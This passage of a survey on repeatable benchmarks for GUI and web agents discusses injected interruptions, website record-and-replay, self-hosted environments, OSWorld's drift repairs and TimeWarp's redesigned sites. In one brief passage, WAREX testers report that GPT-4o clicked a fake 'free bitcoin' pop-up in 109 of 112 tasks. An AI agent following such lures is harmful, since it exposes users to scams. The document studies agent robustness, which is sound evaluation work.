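| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 (69.1%) | 70 (46.1%) | 49 | 14 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 (50.7%) | 60 (39.5%) | 40 | 23 |
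| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 (59.9%) | 41 (27.0%) | 55 | 5 |

GPT-4o solved 22 tasks with an interruption that it had failed without one. The interruption is unlikely to have helped, so most of these successes probably reflect ordinary variation between runs. If so, some of the 35 tasks it solved only without an interruption would also have been lost in a second uninterrupted run. The paper's measure of robustness, the share of previously solved tasks that the agent still solves, is 66.7% for GPT-4o and counts all 35 losses as effects of the interruption. The net loss of 13 tasks, or 8.6 points, is probably closer to the real effect. A second set of uninterrupted runs would show how much of the change is ordinary variation.

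The buttons a dialog offers also affect whether an agent finishes its task. Many of the dialogs had an easy way out, such as "Close" next to "Install Now", and agents usually took it. When Chen and colleagues removed that option, leaving only one button, AgentCPM-GUI-8B's completion rate fell from 82.35% to 9.30% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 96.15% to 41.27%, counting only tasks each model had solved without interruption. The single button led the agent away from its task, for example to install an update, and it then had to find its way back. A high score on two-button dialogs may therefore reflect little more than a habit of pressing "Close".

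**AnTrap**, from *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models. It tested 16 models on 236 Android tasks with ten kinds of disturbance. Three are ordinary interruptions: a pop-up, a screen that stops responding for several steps, and a sudden jump to the home screen or the list of recent apps. Six others alter the agent's screenshots or actions, mostly to imitate the agent's own mistakes, and the last repeatedly presses the Back button.

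At each step, the software triggers the disturbance with probability 0.16, at most once per run and only in the first 80% of the allowed steps. It also allows 15% more steps to give the agent time to recover. If a run ends without a disturbance, the testers try again, up to ten times, so every run they count contains exactly one.

| Success rate (%) | No disturbance | Pop-up | Unresponsive screen | Jump to another screen |
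|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3 | 55.1 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1 | 43.2 | 42.4 | 26.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.7 | 28.0 | 23.7 | 13.6 |

Pop-ups lowered the scores of all 16 models by 1.7 to 19.9 points, with an average drop of 10.7. People's scores did not change, so the tasks were still solvable with the pop-ups.

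The models' scores are pass@3, meaning that a task counts as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds. This makes the drops hard to translate into single runs. If a pop-up cuts the chance of success in one run from 60% to 50%, pass@3 falls by only 6 points, from 94% to 88%. If it cuts the chance from 20% to 10%, pass@3 falls by 22 points, from 49% to 27%. (Both examples assume that the three runs are independent.)

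The retry rule may also exaggerate the effect. A run that finishes in four steps has about a 50% chance of avoiding the disturbance (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.50), and runs that avoid it don't count. This leaves a larger share of long runs, in which the agent may already have been struggling. The testers needed only 1.3 attempts on average, so this bias is probably small.

**WAREX** (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds faults to existing web benchmarks without changing their code. It routes the agent's traffic through a proxy, a program between the browser and the website that can delay or replace responses. The tester chooses which addresses to affect and when, such as on the first visit, on every third visit, or at a set number of random moments.

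The tests used GPT-4o on three benchmarks. WebArena runs copies or imitations of several kinds of site on the testers' own machines, REAL hosts imitations of well-known sites, and WebVoyager uses live sites. The network fault added a 10-second delay and an error page, and the server fault returned error code 500.

| Success rate (%) | Tasks | Proxy without faults | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
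| WebArena | 660 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| REAL | 112 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 42.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |

On WebArena, the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2 after a network error, because agents declared the task impossible and stopped, where most people would have reloaded the page. When Kara and colleagues added a paragraph telling agents to reload, success under network errors rose from 2% to 41% on WebVoyager, almost the score without faults, but stayed near 4% on REAL. The drop in success from network errors therefore depends heavily on the agent's instructions, though the same instruction may not help on every benchmark.

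The browser-control library also affects how well an agent handles delays. When the proxy delayed a page's scripts, agents that used Playwright did noticeably worse once the delay passed 5 seconds, while the agent that used Selenium coped with delays of up to about 30 seconds.

Kara and colleagues also tried a pop-up on REAL that promised free bitcoin, with a large button leading to another website. GPT-4o pressed the button in 109 of the 112 tasks, although agents typically correctly handled harmless pop-ups that had a close button. The result depends on what the dialog offers, as in D-GARA.

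### What injection makes repeatable

A trigger rule lets a tester produce the same kind of interruption again and compare runs with and without it, which live websites rarely allow. But the rules differ in what they hold constant. D-GARA's rules depend on what is on the screen, so an agent that takes another route may never meet the interruption. AnTrap uses a fixed random seed, but step six may be a search page for one agent and a settings menu for another. The test pages built by Jiang and colleagues change after a set time, so a faster model may act before the change.

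The rules also differ in whether the agent sees the interruption. After opening a dialog, D-GARA takes a new screenshot and gives it to the agent. AnTrap's pop-ups also appear in the agent's screenshots, so both test how an agent responds to a dialog it can see. To recreate the consent example, a tester would have to open the dialog after the screenshot and before the click, as Jiang and colleagues do.

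None of these scores gives the failure rate in ordinary use, because the designer decides how often interruptions happen. Let s₀ be the success rate without an interruption, s₁ the rate with one, and q the share of ordinary runs that meet one. The expected success rate is then

s₀ − q(s₀ − s₁),

assuming that interruptions are equally likely in easy and hard tasks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and pop-ups, this is 74.2 − 9.4q. AnTrap sets q to 1 and gets 64.8%. If one run in ten met a pop-up, the figure would be 73.3%.

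Chen and colleagues also chose D-GARA's mix of interruptions to match what they regard as everyday phone use. Network problems make up 43% of the interruptions, and battery or overheating warnings make up 28%. Gemini and GPT-4o recovered from every permission request in tasks they could otherwise solve, so a benchmark with more of those requests would make both look more robust.

GUI-Robust comes from recordings of real use, and 3.8% of its tasks contain an interruption, but that figure is a poor estimate of q for an agent. The volunteers used sites they knew, where they had probably already signed in and answered the cookie notice. An agent that starts each run in a fresh browser will see more sign-in prompts and cookie notices, as well as bot checks that people rarely see. To estimate q, a tester would have to count interruptions in runs where none are injected, with the sites, browser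 settings and network that the agent will use in practice.

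## Can a website be recorded and replayed for an agent?

A tester who injects a pop-up controls one event in a run, but the prices, the layout and everything else on a live site can still change. To hold those constant too, the tester can save everything the site sends to the browser and serve the saved copies in later runs. The kettle then stays in stock at £24.99, and the reference answer stays correct, for as long as the tester keeps the files.

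How well this works depends mainly on whether the agent's actions need a new answer from the site's server.

### How record and replay works

A browser builds a page from many separate files. When the agent opens the kettle results, the browser requests a document and then the images, style sheets and scripts listed in it. The scripts may separately request the list of kettles and their prices. Each request has an address, headers (lines with details such as cookies) and a method, usually GET to fetch something or POST to send data in the request's body. The server returns a response with its own headers and body.

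Record and replay has four steps:

1. While a person or an agent uses the site, software in the browser, or between the browser and the network, saves every request together with its response.
2. The software computes a key from each request, for example from its method and address, and stores the response under that key.
3. For a later run, the tester cuts the browser off from the network so that live content can't mix with the recording.
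4. When the browser makes a request, the software computes its key in the same way and returns the stored response. If there is no response under that key, the browser gets an error or a substitute.

The browser still runs the page's scripts during a replay, so menus can open and sliders can move, unlike in a dataset of saved screenshots such as GUI-Robust, where clicks have no effect.

Shi, Karpathy and colleagues recorded websites for agents in an early project, *World of Bits* (2017). They asked crowdworkers to write questions and show, with keyboard and mouse, how to answer them on real websites. They saved the traffic to create "a reproducible offline approximation" of each site.

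Two common file formats for website recordings are HAR (HTTP Archive) and WARC (Web ARChive). Both store the headers and bodies of requests and responses, along with details such as time stamps. *Web Execution Bundles* (Hantke, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes the differences between the formats as minor. For example, WARC removes duplicate requests that HAR keeps.

An ordinary trace contains none of these files, so a replay is possible only if someone records the traffic during the run. This takes little storage. In tests by Hantke and colleagues, the HAR file for one visit to a popular site averaged 13.6 MB, so a kettle run that opened six pages of that size would need about 80 MB.

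### Matching a new request to a recorded one

Suppose the agent sorts the kettles by price during the recording, and the browser requests this address on the shop's server:

`/search?q=kettle&min=1.5&sort=price&t=1791367200&sid=9f3a`

The first three values are the search word, the minimum capacity and the sort order. The value after `t` is the time in seconds, and `sid` is a session token, which the shop uses to recognise one visit. In a replay a day later, the same click produces this request:

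`/search?q=kettle&min=1.5&sort=price&t=1791453600&sid=c27e`

If the key is the whole address, the lookup fails because the time and the token have changed. The agent sees an error or an empty list, even though the right page is in the store. Removing `t` and `sid` from both addresses before comparing them fixes this, since both become `/search?q=kettle&min=1.5&sort=price`.

Removing too much causes a different problem. Before the agent sorted the list during the recording, it saw the same results in the shop's default order, at an address with `sort=relevance`. If the rule also removes `sort`, the two pages share one key:

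| What the key keeps | What the lookup returns when the agent sorts by price |
|---|---|
| The whole address | Nothing |
| `q`, `min` and `sort` | The list sorted by price |
| `q` and `min` | Either list, depending on which one the software kept |

If the software kept the first page, the agent will still get the default order when it clicks "Price: low to high", perhaps with a £39.99 kettle at the top. If it trusts the sorting, it will report the wrong kettle. The trace will show a correct click followed by a normal-looking page, so a reader is likely to blame the agent.

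A key that keeps too much of the request usually causes failed lookups, which a tester can count, but one that keeps too little returns a plausible page with no error. What to keep also differs between sites, because `t` may be a time stamp on one site and a product type on another.

Weblica, a system from Kar and colleagues at Apple, removes changing values from addresses, headers and the bodies of POST requests, using separate rules for each site. If no recorded request matches strictly, it tries progressively looser comparisons. This finds matches for some requests that the rules missed, but it carries the risk in the table's last row. If the agent searches for kettles of at least 1.7 litres and the recording only has the 1.5-litre search, returning an error would be more accurate than returning the nearest match.

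### Writing the rules automatically

Someone has to study a site's traffic to find out which values change, which is slow work for thousands of sites. Kar and colleagues automated it as follows:

1. An agent based on the model Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct carries out a task on the live site, and the software records all the traffic without removing anything.
2. The software plays the session back and lists the requests that have no exact match.
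3. It compares each of these with similar requests in the recording to find the values that changed. For the kettle search, these would be `t` and `sid`.
4. From these reports, the pipeline writes rules for the site. It also makes up responses for requests that the page can do without, such as those to visitor-counting services.
5. It plays the session back again with no network access at all, to test the rules.
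6. It keeps the session only if the agent can still complete the task on the recorded site.

The comparison in step 3 finds only values that differ between the recording and the playback. If both happen on the same afternoon, a value that changes once a day might look permanent, and the rule would fail the next morning.

Kar and colleagues drew their tasks from a collection covering 146,000 websites and produced 15,600 recorded environments and tasks. *MintAct* (2026), which presents an agent for several kinds of digital environment, uses the same cache as one of its sources of web tasks.

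Step 6 removes broken recordings but, like the model check used for PERSONATRAIL, favours tasks that the checking agent finds easy. Suppose all the recordings are perfect, and the agent solves half the tasks with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, for an average success rate of 50%. After one attempt at each task, the filter keeps 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, so four-fifths of the remaining tasks are easy. The same agent would now average 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) without having improved.

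The filter probably also removes more of the sites that constantly load new content, because they are harder to replay and so the agent is more likely to fail on them. A failure at step 6 could be the fault of either the recording or the agent. Replaying the original actions with a script would test the recording separately.

The remaining tasks also have no network delays or bot checks. *MintAct* lists this as an advantage of serving sites locally, and for training it is. But delays and bot checks are among the interruptions that make agents fail on live sites, so an agent may score higher on recorded sites than on the same sites live.

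### Short tasks on archived pages

*WARC-Bench* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from WARC files. Its 438 tasks are short pieces of larger jobs, and a person can complete each one in at most 20 actions. The tasks include setting two dates in a calendar, showing only the open tickets in a help-desk program and finding a figure in a table of crime statistics.

The test set has 200 tasks, all on recordings of real websites. The other 238 tasks are for development, and 178 of them use websites that a language model generated. Each environment is a single WARC file with a starting address and, in some cases, the time of the recording. Every run gets its own copy, so an agent can't affect other runs or change the real site.

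A short program checks the result of each task. For a slider task, the program reads the slider's value from the page and passes the run if the value is 4. For a question about towing charges, it compares the agent's answer with the correct total of 657. These programs check only the final page or the answer, so the agent may take any route. They also don't need the site's server, because the slider's position is held in the browser and the towing charges are on a recorded page.

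When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, completed 64.8% of the test tasks. Three people who had not helped build the benchmark averaged 87.1% on the 60 development tasks that use real sites. They struggled most with long texts and the required answer formats. A badly broken recording would have stopped them too, so most of these recordings probably worked well enough for their tasks.

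That result applies to sites that can be recorded in the first place. Srivastava and colleagues selected 29 real websites partly because they worked as archives, and they describe three limits of the method:

- **Unrecorded interactions.** If an action needs a file that is not in the archive, the replay software displays an error.
- **Blocked recording.** It is often impossible to archive sites that block robots or use Cloudflare, a service that many sites use to keep out automated visitors.
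- **Changing addresses.** Time stamps, random numbers and session tokens in addresses need careful handling, as in the kettle search.

The first limit quickly becomes more serious as the number of choices grows. If the shop offers five capacity settings, four sort orders and ten pages of results, a single search word leads to 200 different lists. An agent that records the kettle task might open three of them. A later agent that chooses another filter needs a list that wasn't recorded, even if its route is sensible. The problem is smaller if the shop sends the full list once and the browser sorts it, because sorting then requires no further requests to the server.

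Free-text search is harder still, since nobody can record every phrase an agent might type. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebAnything* that a replay preserves what the recorder observed, but an agent can do only what the captured content allows. Public archives are also incomplete. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on several versions of the same sites, rejects the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine as a test environment partly because links to unarchived pages lead to errors.

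Short tasks reduce this risk because they offer fewer chances to leave the recording. For the same reason, a high score on WARC-Bench is weaker evidence about the full kettle task, which combines a search, a filter, a sort and several product pages.

The archive also doesn't stop the browser's clock. One WARC-Bench task is to select travel dates in March and April 2025, so it can expire like the WebVoyager tasks with fixed dates. Setting the browser's clock to the time of the recording avoids this.

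### How closely a replayed page behaves like the original

A page's scripts run again in each replay and may behave differently, even when every requested file is in the store. Hantke and colleagues tested how often this happens.

They visited the sites on a list of the 10,000 most popular and completed 8,479 visits. Each visit passed through a HAR recorder and a WARC recorder at the same time, so both captured the same traffic. The browser was a modified version of Chromium, the open-source program behind Google Chrome. It also logged what the page did, using a new format called .web.

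During the live visits, Hantke and colleagues inserted code into each page to count its scripts' calls to two groups of browser functions. One group reads and changes the page's styling, and the other passes messages between parts of a page, such as an article and the frame that holds an advertisement. They then replayed the HAR and WARC files and counted again. Some files couldn't be replayed, which left 8,150 sites for the comparison.

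For each function on each site, they checked whether the number of calls was exactly the same as in the live visit. This gave 42,179 comparisons:

| | Same number of calls | More calls | Fewer calls | Average difference per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR replay | 54% | 5% | 42% | 13.9% |
| WARC replay | 54% | 4% | 42% | 13.3% |
| .web log | 93% | 7% | Under 1% | 0.7% |

Most of the mismatches in the replays were missing calls. On one live page, a Google advertisement loaded after a few seconds and its scripts changed the styling many times. In the replay, the advertising server was unavailable, so the space showed only a static logo. Sites with Cloudflare's bot protection also tended to make fewer calls in replay, probably because their scripts exchange messages with Cloudflare's servers. Extra calls were less common, and probably occurred because files arrived sooner without network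 delays and some repeating scripts started earlier.

The 93% for the .web format measures how closely the log's counts match those of the inserted code during the same live visit, so it doesn't show that the format replays pages better. Most of the remaining 7% are calls that the modified browser recorded and the inserted code missed. A researcher can use the log to find out exactly what a page did, but it holds only what happened the first time, so an agent can't use it to try a different click. The .web bundle includes a HAR file, but replaying that file would bring back the problems in the table's first row.

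The 54% is not the share of pages that look right to an agent that sees only the screen. The test counted a mismatch even when a function ran 500 times in the live visit and 499 times in the replay, and many calls, such as a script repeatedly reading the width of a box, have no visible effect. But some differences do change the screen, as the missing advertisement did, and they can move the links that the agent needs to click.

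The test also only loaded pages, without clicking on anything. Another experiment in the same paper, slightly closer to an agent's needs, counted sites whose scripts add inline event handlers, which are code attached to an element that runs when something happens to it, such as a click. The live visits found them on 1,644 sites, the WARC replays on 1,472 (about 10% fewer) and the HAR replays on 1,368 (about 17% fewer). Many of the lost handlers may belong to advertisements, but if one belongs to a button the agent needs, clicking that button in a replay will do nothing.

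Hantke and colleagues used general replay tools, while Weblica writes rules for each site and checks whether an agent can finish its task. Weblica's recordings may therefore be more reliable for those tasks, though one agent's success on one route is little evidence that the rest of the site replays correctly. A more direct test would perform the same actions on the live site and on a fresh recording of it, and compare the screenshots after each action.

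Recordings can also stop working properly as browsers change, even though their files stay the same. Since 2015, Chromium has refused to load scripts sent over an unencrypted connection on an otherwise encrypted page. A page recorded in 2010 may depend on such scripts, and a current browser will block them. A tester who wants a recording to behave the same way in five years should save the browser version along with it.

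### Which tasks a replay can support

The parts of the kettle task, and some natural extensions of it, differ in what they need from the shop's server:

| Action | Does a replay support it? |
|---|---|
| Reading a price or delivery date on a recorded page | Yes |
| Opening a menu, moving a slider or choosing a date | Usually, if the page's own scripts do the work |
| Sorting or filtering the results | If the browser does it, or if the recording includes that choice |
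| Searching with new words | Only if the recording includes the same search |
| Adding the kettle to the basket | Only if the site keeps the basket in the browser |
| Buying the kettle, messaging the seller or changing the delivery address | No |

Replay works best for tasks that only involve reading, because the same request should always return the same page. Purchases and messages change what a request should return. For example, a request for the basket page should return an empty basket before the agent adds a kettle, and a basket with one kettle in it afterwards. A recording that keeps one response per request can return only one of these. The software could return the responses in the order it recorded them, but that fails when an agent opens the basket at a different point in the run.

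A replay can make a wrong purchase look right. Suppose the recording contains a successful order for the £24.99 kettle, and a later agent orders a £39.99 one by mistake. The browser sends a POST request with the wrong product number. A replay server that requires an exact match with a recorded request returns an error, but one that ignores the product number returns the recorded confirmation page, which shows the right kettle at the right price. A verifier that reads the final screenshot would pass the run.

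No server has stored either order, so a verifier has no records to check instead. Kar and colleagues describe recorded sites as static, partial views of live ones. For tasks that change something, they use coding agents to generate artificial websites, which keep values such as the contents of a basket in the browser's own storage. Xie and colleagues rebuild real sites as working local copies, in which saved changes affect the pages the agent opens later.

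## Do self-hosted sites and virtual machines stop the drift?

A replay can't handle the kettle order because no server stores it. A tester can fix this by running the shop's software, its product database and the agent's browser on machines that the tester controls. Adding a kettle then puts it in the basket, and the tester can restore everything to its starting state afterwards.

Self-hosted sites and virtual machines stop drift in whatever the tester saves and restores, but not in what the machine fetches from outside or recomputes during each run. OSWorld turned out to depend heavily on both.

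### How a controlled test runs

A virtual machine keeps its disk in a file, so a copy of that file preserves the operating system, the programs and the documents together. Some software can also save the machine's memory, with programs still open. A test of the kettle task, extended to include buying the kettle, then has four steps:

1. The tester restores the snapshot, in which the shop has its full catalogue and no orders.
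2. A setup script prepares the task. It might sign in to a test account, enter a delivery address and open the shop's front page.
3. The agent takes screenshots and acts until it stops or reaches a step limit.
4. A program reads the final state. It looks in the shop's database and passes the run if it finds exactly one new order, for the right kettle and the right address.

The program in step 4 doesn't use the screen, so a misleading confirmation page can't affect its result. But the run has changed the database, and unless the tester restores the snapshot again, the next agent will start with an order already in the account.

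The snapshot is identical every time, but the setup script runs again before each attempt and may not produce the same result.

### From WebArena to generated worlds

WebArena set the pattern for self-hosted websites. According to *WebForge*, it has 812 tasks on four self-contained web applications, with programs that check the results. GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks and people 78.24%. Self-hosted copies of sites can be large, and WebArena's copy of Wikipedia alone takes up 89 GB, according to *TimeWarp*.

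OSWorld extended the approach to a whole desktop in April 2024. Its agents use ordinary programs such as LibreOffice, GIMP and Chrome in a virtual machine, and code checks the resulting files and settings.

*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) provides imitations of 11 well-known sites, such as "Omnizon" for Amazon, and 112 tasks to do on them. Prices, stock, messages, dates and time zones never change. Each site stores the agent's changes in the browser's local storage rather than on a server, and opening a special URL clears them. For tasks that change something, a program compares the storage before and after the run. For tasks that ask a question, a model grades the answer. In April 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, completed 46 of the 112 tasks (41%).

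Garg and colleagues host the sites on public servers, so testers don't have to install them. But anyone who uses the hosted copies relies on the team to keep them online and unchanged.

The ten sites in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* form a benchmark called WebStep, with 180 tasks per site. For each task, a program generates a catalogue from a fixed random seed. In a kettle task, the catalogue would hold exactly one kettle that meets every condition, perhaps alongside several with the same title and price in the search results but a different seller or delivery policy on their product pages.

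A formal model of each site determines what every action does, and the page on the screen is drawn from that model. Each run therefore produces an exact list of states as well as screenshots. Researchers can find the last state that a failed run and a successful run share and compare the next action in each, which they can't do on a live site. When neither action was the final step of the task, the failing agent most often went wrong by opening an item's page, usually the wrong item's.

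The websites behave identically in every run, but the agents may not. Three of the six agents ran with randomness in their choices turned off. A fourth, Qwen3.5, ran with it on, so its runs can differ. The two agents hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic can also vary.

The sites repeat so well partly because they leave out many causes of drift, such as live content updates, personalised recommendations, slow-loading parts and content from other companies. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with any of these. The success rates also include runs in which the agent reached the right item and had enough information to act but never performed the final action, so Claude's 85.3%, the highest in the test, is not the share of orders it completed.

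### What a snapshot leaves out

| Left out | How it could spoil the kettle task |
|---|---|
| Clock | The restored machine picks up today's date, so "Friday" falls months after every delivery date in the database |
| Certificates | The shop's security certificate has expired, and the browser shows a warning instead of the shop |
| Remote services | The shop loads a map or payment form from another company, which has changed it |
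| Software versions | The browser updates itself after the restore |
| Timing | The browser opens slowly on a busy computer, and the setup script types before it is ready |
| Screen layout | A different resolution or toolbar position moves the buttons |

**The clock** is still a problem even when every website is self-hosted. For WebArena's shop administration site, OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) tells the agent that a report on the shop's entire history should run from 1 January 2022 to "Today". This still works because later days add no orders. But a report on "last month" would be correct only while the clock matched the data.

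Setting the clock back solves this and makes the self-hosted shop's expired certificate valid again. But certificates also have a start date, so a browser with its clock set to 2024 will reject a live website whose certificate dates from 2026. If a task uses both an old self-hosted site and a live one, there may be no date on which both certificates are valid.

**Screen layout** can affect a score even when the task stays the same. OpenAI ran OSWorld on the virtual machine that the benchmark's makers distribute, but moved the dock (the bar of program icons) from the left of the screen to the right, and found that this slightly improved its agent's performance. OpenAI gives no figure or reason, so the effect may be very small. Still, restoring the published snapshot exactly will not recreate the conditions of OpenAI's runs.

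According to the same document, OpenAI removed 35 broken WebVoyager tasks before scoring, a number missing from Akkil and colleagues' comparison of WebVoyager scores. If OpenAI's agent had failed all 35, its reported 87% would have been about 82% of the full 643 tasks.

### What went wrong in OSWorld

D'Oro and colleagues' blind script succeeded so often that much of OSWorld must repeat from run to run. But some tasks sent the agent to public websites, and a snapshot of the desktop restores the browser but not the sites it visits.

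XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, describes what happened over the benchmark's first 15 months in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). It names many of the sites involved but doesn't count the tasks that depended on them.

| Problem | Examples | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Google and shopping sites treated agents as robots; NBA.com restricted access by location; Budget.com added a CAPTCHA | Proxies, a fixed network address for some tasks, or a similar site, such as Ticketek in place of SeatGeek |
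| Redesign | Apple's comparison page changed its address format; Rentalcars.com changed how it loads results | Checking the page's address instead of its code, and accepting close matches |
| Passing time | Bookings fell outside the available dates | Longer booking windows, new locations and relative dates |
| Missing setup files | Google Drive blocked downloads | Moving the files to Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets |
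| Slow starts | LibreOffice took a minute to open the first time on some cloud machines | Waiting for each program to open, and a smaller machine image |

In one case, Speedtest.net removed the button for exporting results as a spreadsheet file, so an agent could no longer carry out the original instruction there.

The Google Drive problem affected tasks that had nothing to do with the web. The setup scripts downloaded each task's starting files from Drive, and the checking programs downloaded the correct results from it. When too many people ran the benchmark, Drive temporarily blocked downloads for everyone. During a block, a tester could restore the snapshot perfectly but could not download the starting files.

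Timing caused a less obvious kind of failure. One task asks the agent to copy a picture from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. To put the cursor on the ninth line, the setup script presses the Down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. If the word processor is still loading, the keystrokes have no effect and the cursor stays on the first line. An agent that correctly pastes the picture at the cursor then fails the check, and the final state makes the script's error look like the agent's.

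XLANG Lab collected over 300 pieces of feedback from users including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, and about ten people spent roughly two months on the repairs. The post doesn't give their hours, but full-time work would total more than 3,000 hours, compared with just over 400 for the checks before the original release.

Some of the 300 pieces of feedback were about problems other than drift, such as instructions that had been unclear from the start and checkers that rejected correct work. One task was to join two tables, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with the second table's header row, so more than one result was reasonable. The post does not break the total down by cause.

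To keep old and new scores as comparable as possible, the team changed the checkers where it could and rewrote instructions only when necessary. It also marked tasks that depend on sites that can change, so testers can find them. Some of these sites remain in the benchmark and can change again.

### How the repairs affected scores

After the repairs, XLANG Lab reran a range of agents. The best system, CoACT-1, scored 60.76%, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 43.9% and GPT-4o scored 5%. The post doesn't give any agent's scores on both the old and new versions under the same conditions, so these results don't show how much the repairs changed any agent's score.

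It is also unclear whether the changes raise or lower scores overall. A checker that accepts more correct solutions raises scores, but the team also reclassified some tasks. An agent that earned credit for declaring a task impossible would now fail if the new checker requires a solution. To measure the overall effect, a tester would have to run the same agent several times on both versions in the same week.

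The missing comparison also affects the claim that CoACT-1 reached 84.4% of human performance. The post divides CoACT-1's score of 60.76% on the repaired tasks by the roughly 72% that people scored on the unrepaired tasks in the original study. If the repairs would have helped people too, the agent is further behind them than the ratio indicates.

Conditions other than the environment also affected scores. The model o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0% on the repaired benchmark, depending on how many steps it could take.

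XLANG Lab also worried that testers were quietly fixing or changing tasks on their own machines and publishing scores from different versions of OSWorld. It now runs agents itself, on rented Amazon servers, before listing a result as verified. Up to 50 machines can run at once, which cuts an evaluation from over ten hours to minutes and leaves less time for websites to change partway through. The platform keeps the host machines and task files constant, but websites such as NBA.com can still change.

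### How OSWorld 2.0 handles outside services

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaces the live services its tasks need with 31 self-hosted websites, including email, banking, team chat and a visa application portal. The median of its 108 tasks takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the earlier OSWorld. Each task starts from a prepared set of files, messages and accounts whose names, dates and amounts agree with one another.

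Some tasks include deliberate changes. Ten belong to a "dynamic environment" category, where new information such as an email can arrive while the agent works. Six others involve a screen that keeps changing, such as a booking site where a pop-up moves while the agent decides where to click. Because the testers control the sites, they can repeat these events for every agent.

However, a slower model gives the pop-up more time to move, so a provider that speeds up its servers could improve a model's score on that task without changing the model.

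The setup still depends on the outside internet in two ways. All web traffic passes through a residential proxy, which makes requests appear to come from a home internet connection, and agents can browse the open web. An agent that looks up instructions for an unfamiliar program reads whatever the page contains that day.

The other dependency is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answers the agent's questions as a simulated user and acts as a judge. Model judges decide 11.53% of the total score, and no more than half the score of any one task. If Anthropic withdraws the model, its replacement could score the same work differently. To reduce this risk, the team tested the judge's instructions on labelled examples with several models.

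The OSWorld-Verified repairs replaced the old tasks in place. *OSWorld 2.0* instead reports every result for a dated release, v2026.06.24, so a reader can tell exactly which files each score is for.

Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the new tasks, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The length and complexity of the tasks probably explain most of this difference, so it is weak evidence of the effect of replacing live sites with self-hosted ones.

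### Making a redesign repeatable

Unlike the methods above, *TimeWarp* changes its websites on purpose and holds everything else fixed. Its three sites are an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop with about 1.18 million products. Each site has six versions, v1 to v6. The first five imitate web design from the early internet to the present, and v6 has a minimal design.

The versions differ in layout and features as well as colours and fonts. On some older pages, the search box is at the bottom and long articles have no table of contents. Version 5 has pop-up advertisements and search suggestions. The articles, products and correct answers stay the same, so a difference in scores should come from the design or from chance. The 231 goals, each repeated in six versions, make 1,386 tasks.

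The agents in the main tests were open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Some received the page as text, either as its code or as an accessibility tree (a structured list of the page's elements). Others received a screenshot, with or without numbered labels on the elements.

| Success rate (%) | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
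| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, labelled screenshot | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, plain screenshot | 8.7 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 8.1 |

The same model solved eight times as many tasks on v4 as on v1 when it used labelled screenshots, while its scores with text differed by 8.1 points between the best and worst site versions. *TimeWarp* suggests that scores vary less with text because a redesign changes a page's appearance more than its structure.

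Chance would produce some of these gaps even if design made no difference. The benchmark has 128 goals for training and 103 for testing, and each score averages 309 runs, three per test goal. If an agent's true success rate were 20% on every version, its best and worst scores could still differ by about 6 points on average. The 18.8-point gap for labelled screenshots is far larger than that, but many of the text agents' gaps are not, so the evidence that redesigns hurt text agents is weak.

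**Training on one version** made the effect of design much clearer. The next table shows Qwen-3 4B, which read the accessibility tree:

| Trained on | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No TimeWarp data | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| v1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| v5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| v1 to v5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

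Training on v1 barely helped the agent on v1 and halved its score on v5. Training on five versions raised its score on all of them and on v6, which it had not seen. The order of training may also matter. When the team trained a model on v6 and then on v1, its score on v6 fell.

The five-version agent also had about five times as many training examples as either single-version agent. Scores in the paper rise with the number of examples, so some of the improvement may come from quantity instead of variety. A fairer test would give every agent the same number of examples and change only how many designs those examples cover.

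The team's method for collecting those examples is also useful for repeating old tasks. Clicks recorded on one version don't work on another, so people refined a written plan for each goal on a single version, and a stronger model then followed the plan on all six. It succeeded on 757 of the 768 training tasks. A plan such as "search for kettles, filter by capacity, then check the delivery date" can still work after a redesign that breaks every click in the original trace.

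These results cover only redesigns, because the data never change and the sites have no bot checks. A real shop's next redesign may be much smaller than the change from v1 to v5, and larger models may handle redesigns better than the ones tested.

### Do realism, repeatability and scale conflict?

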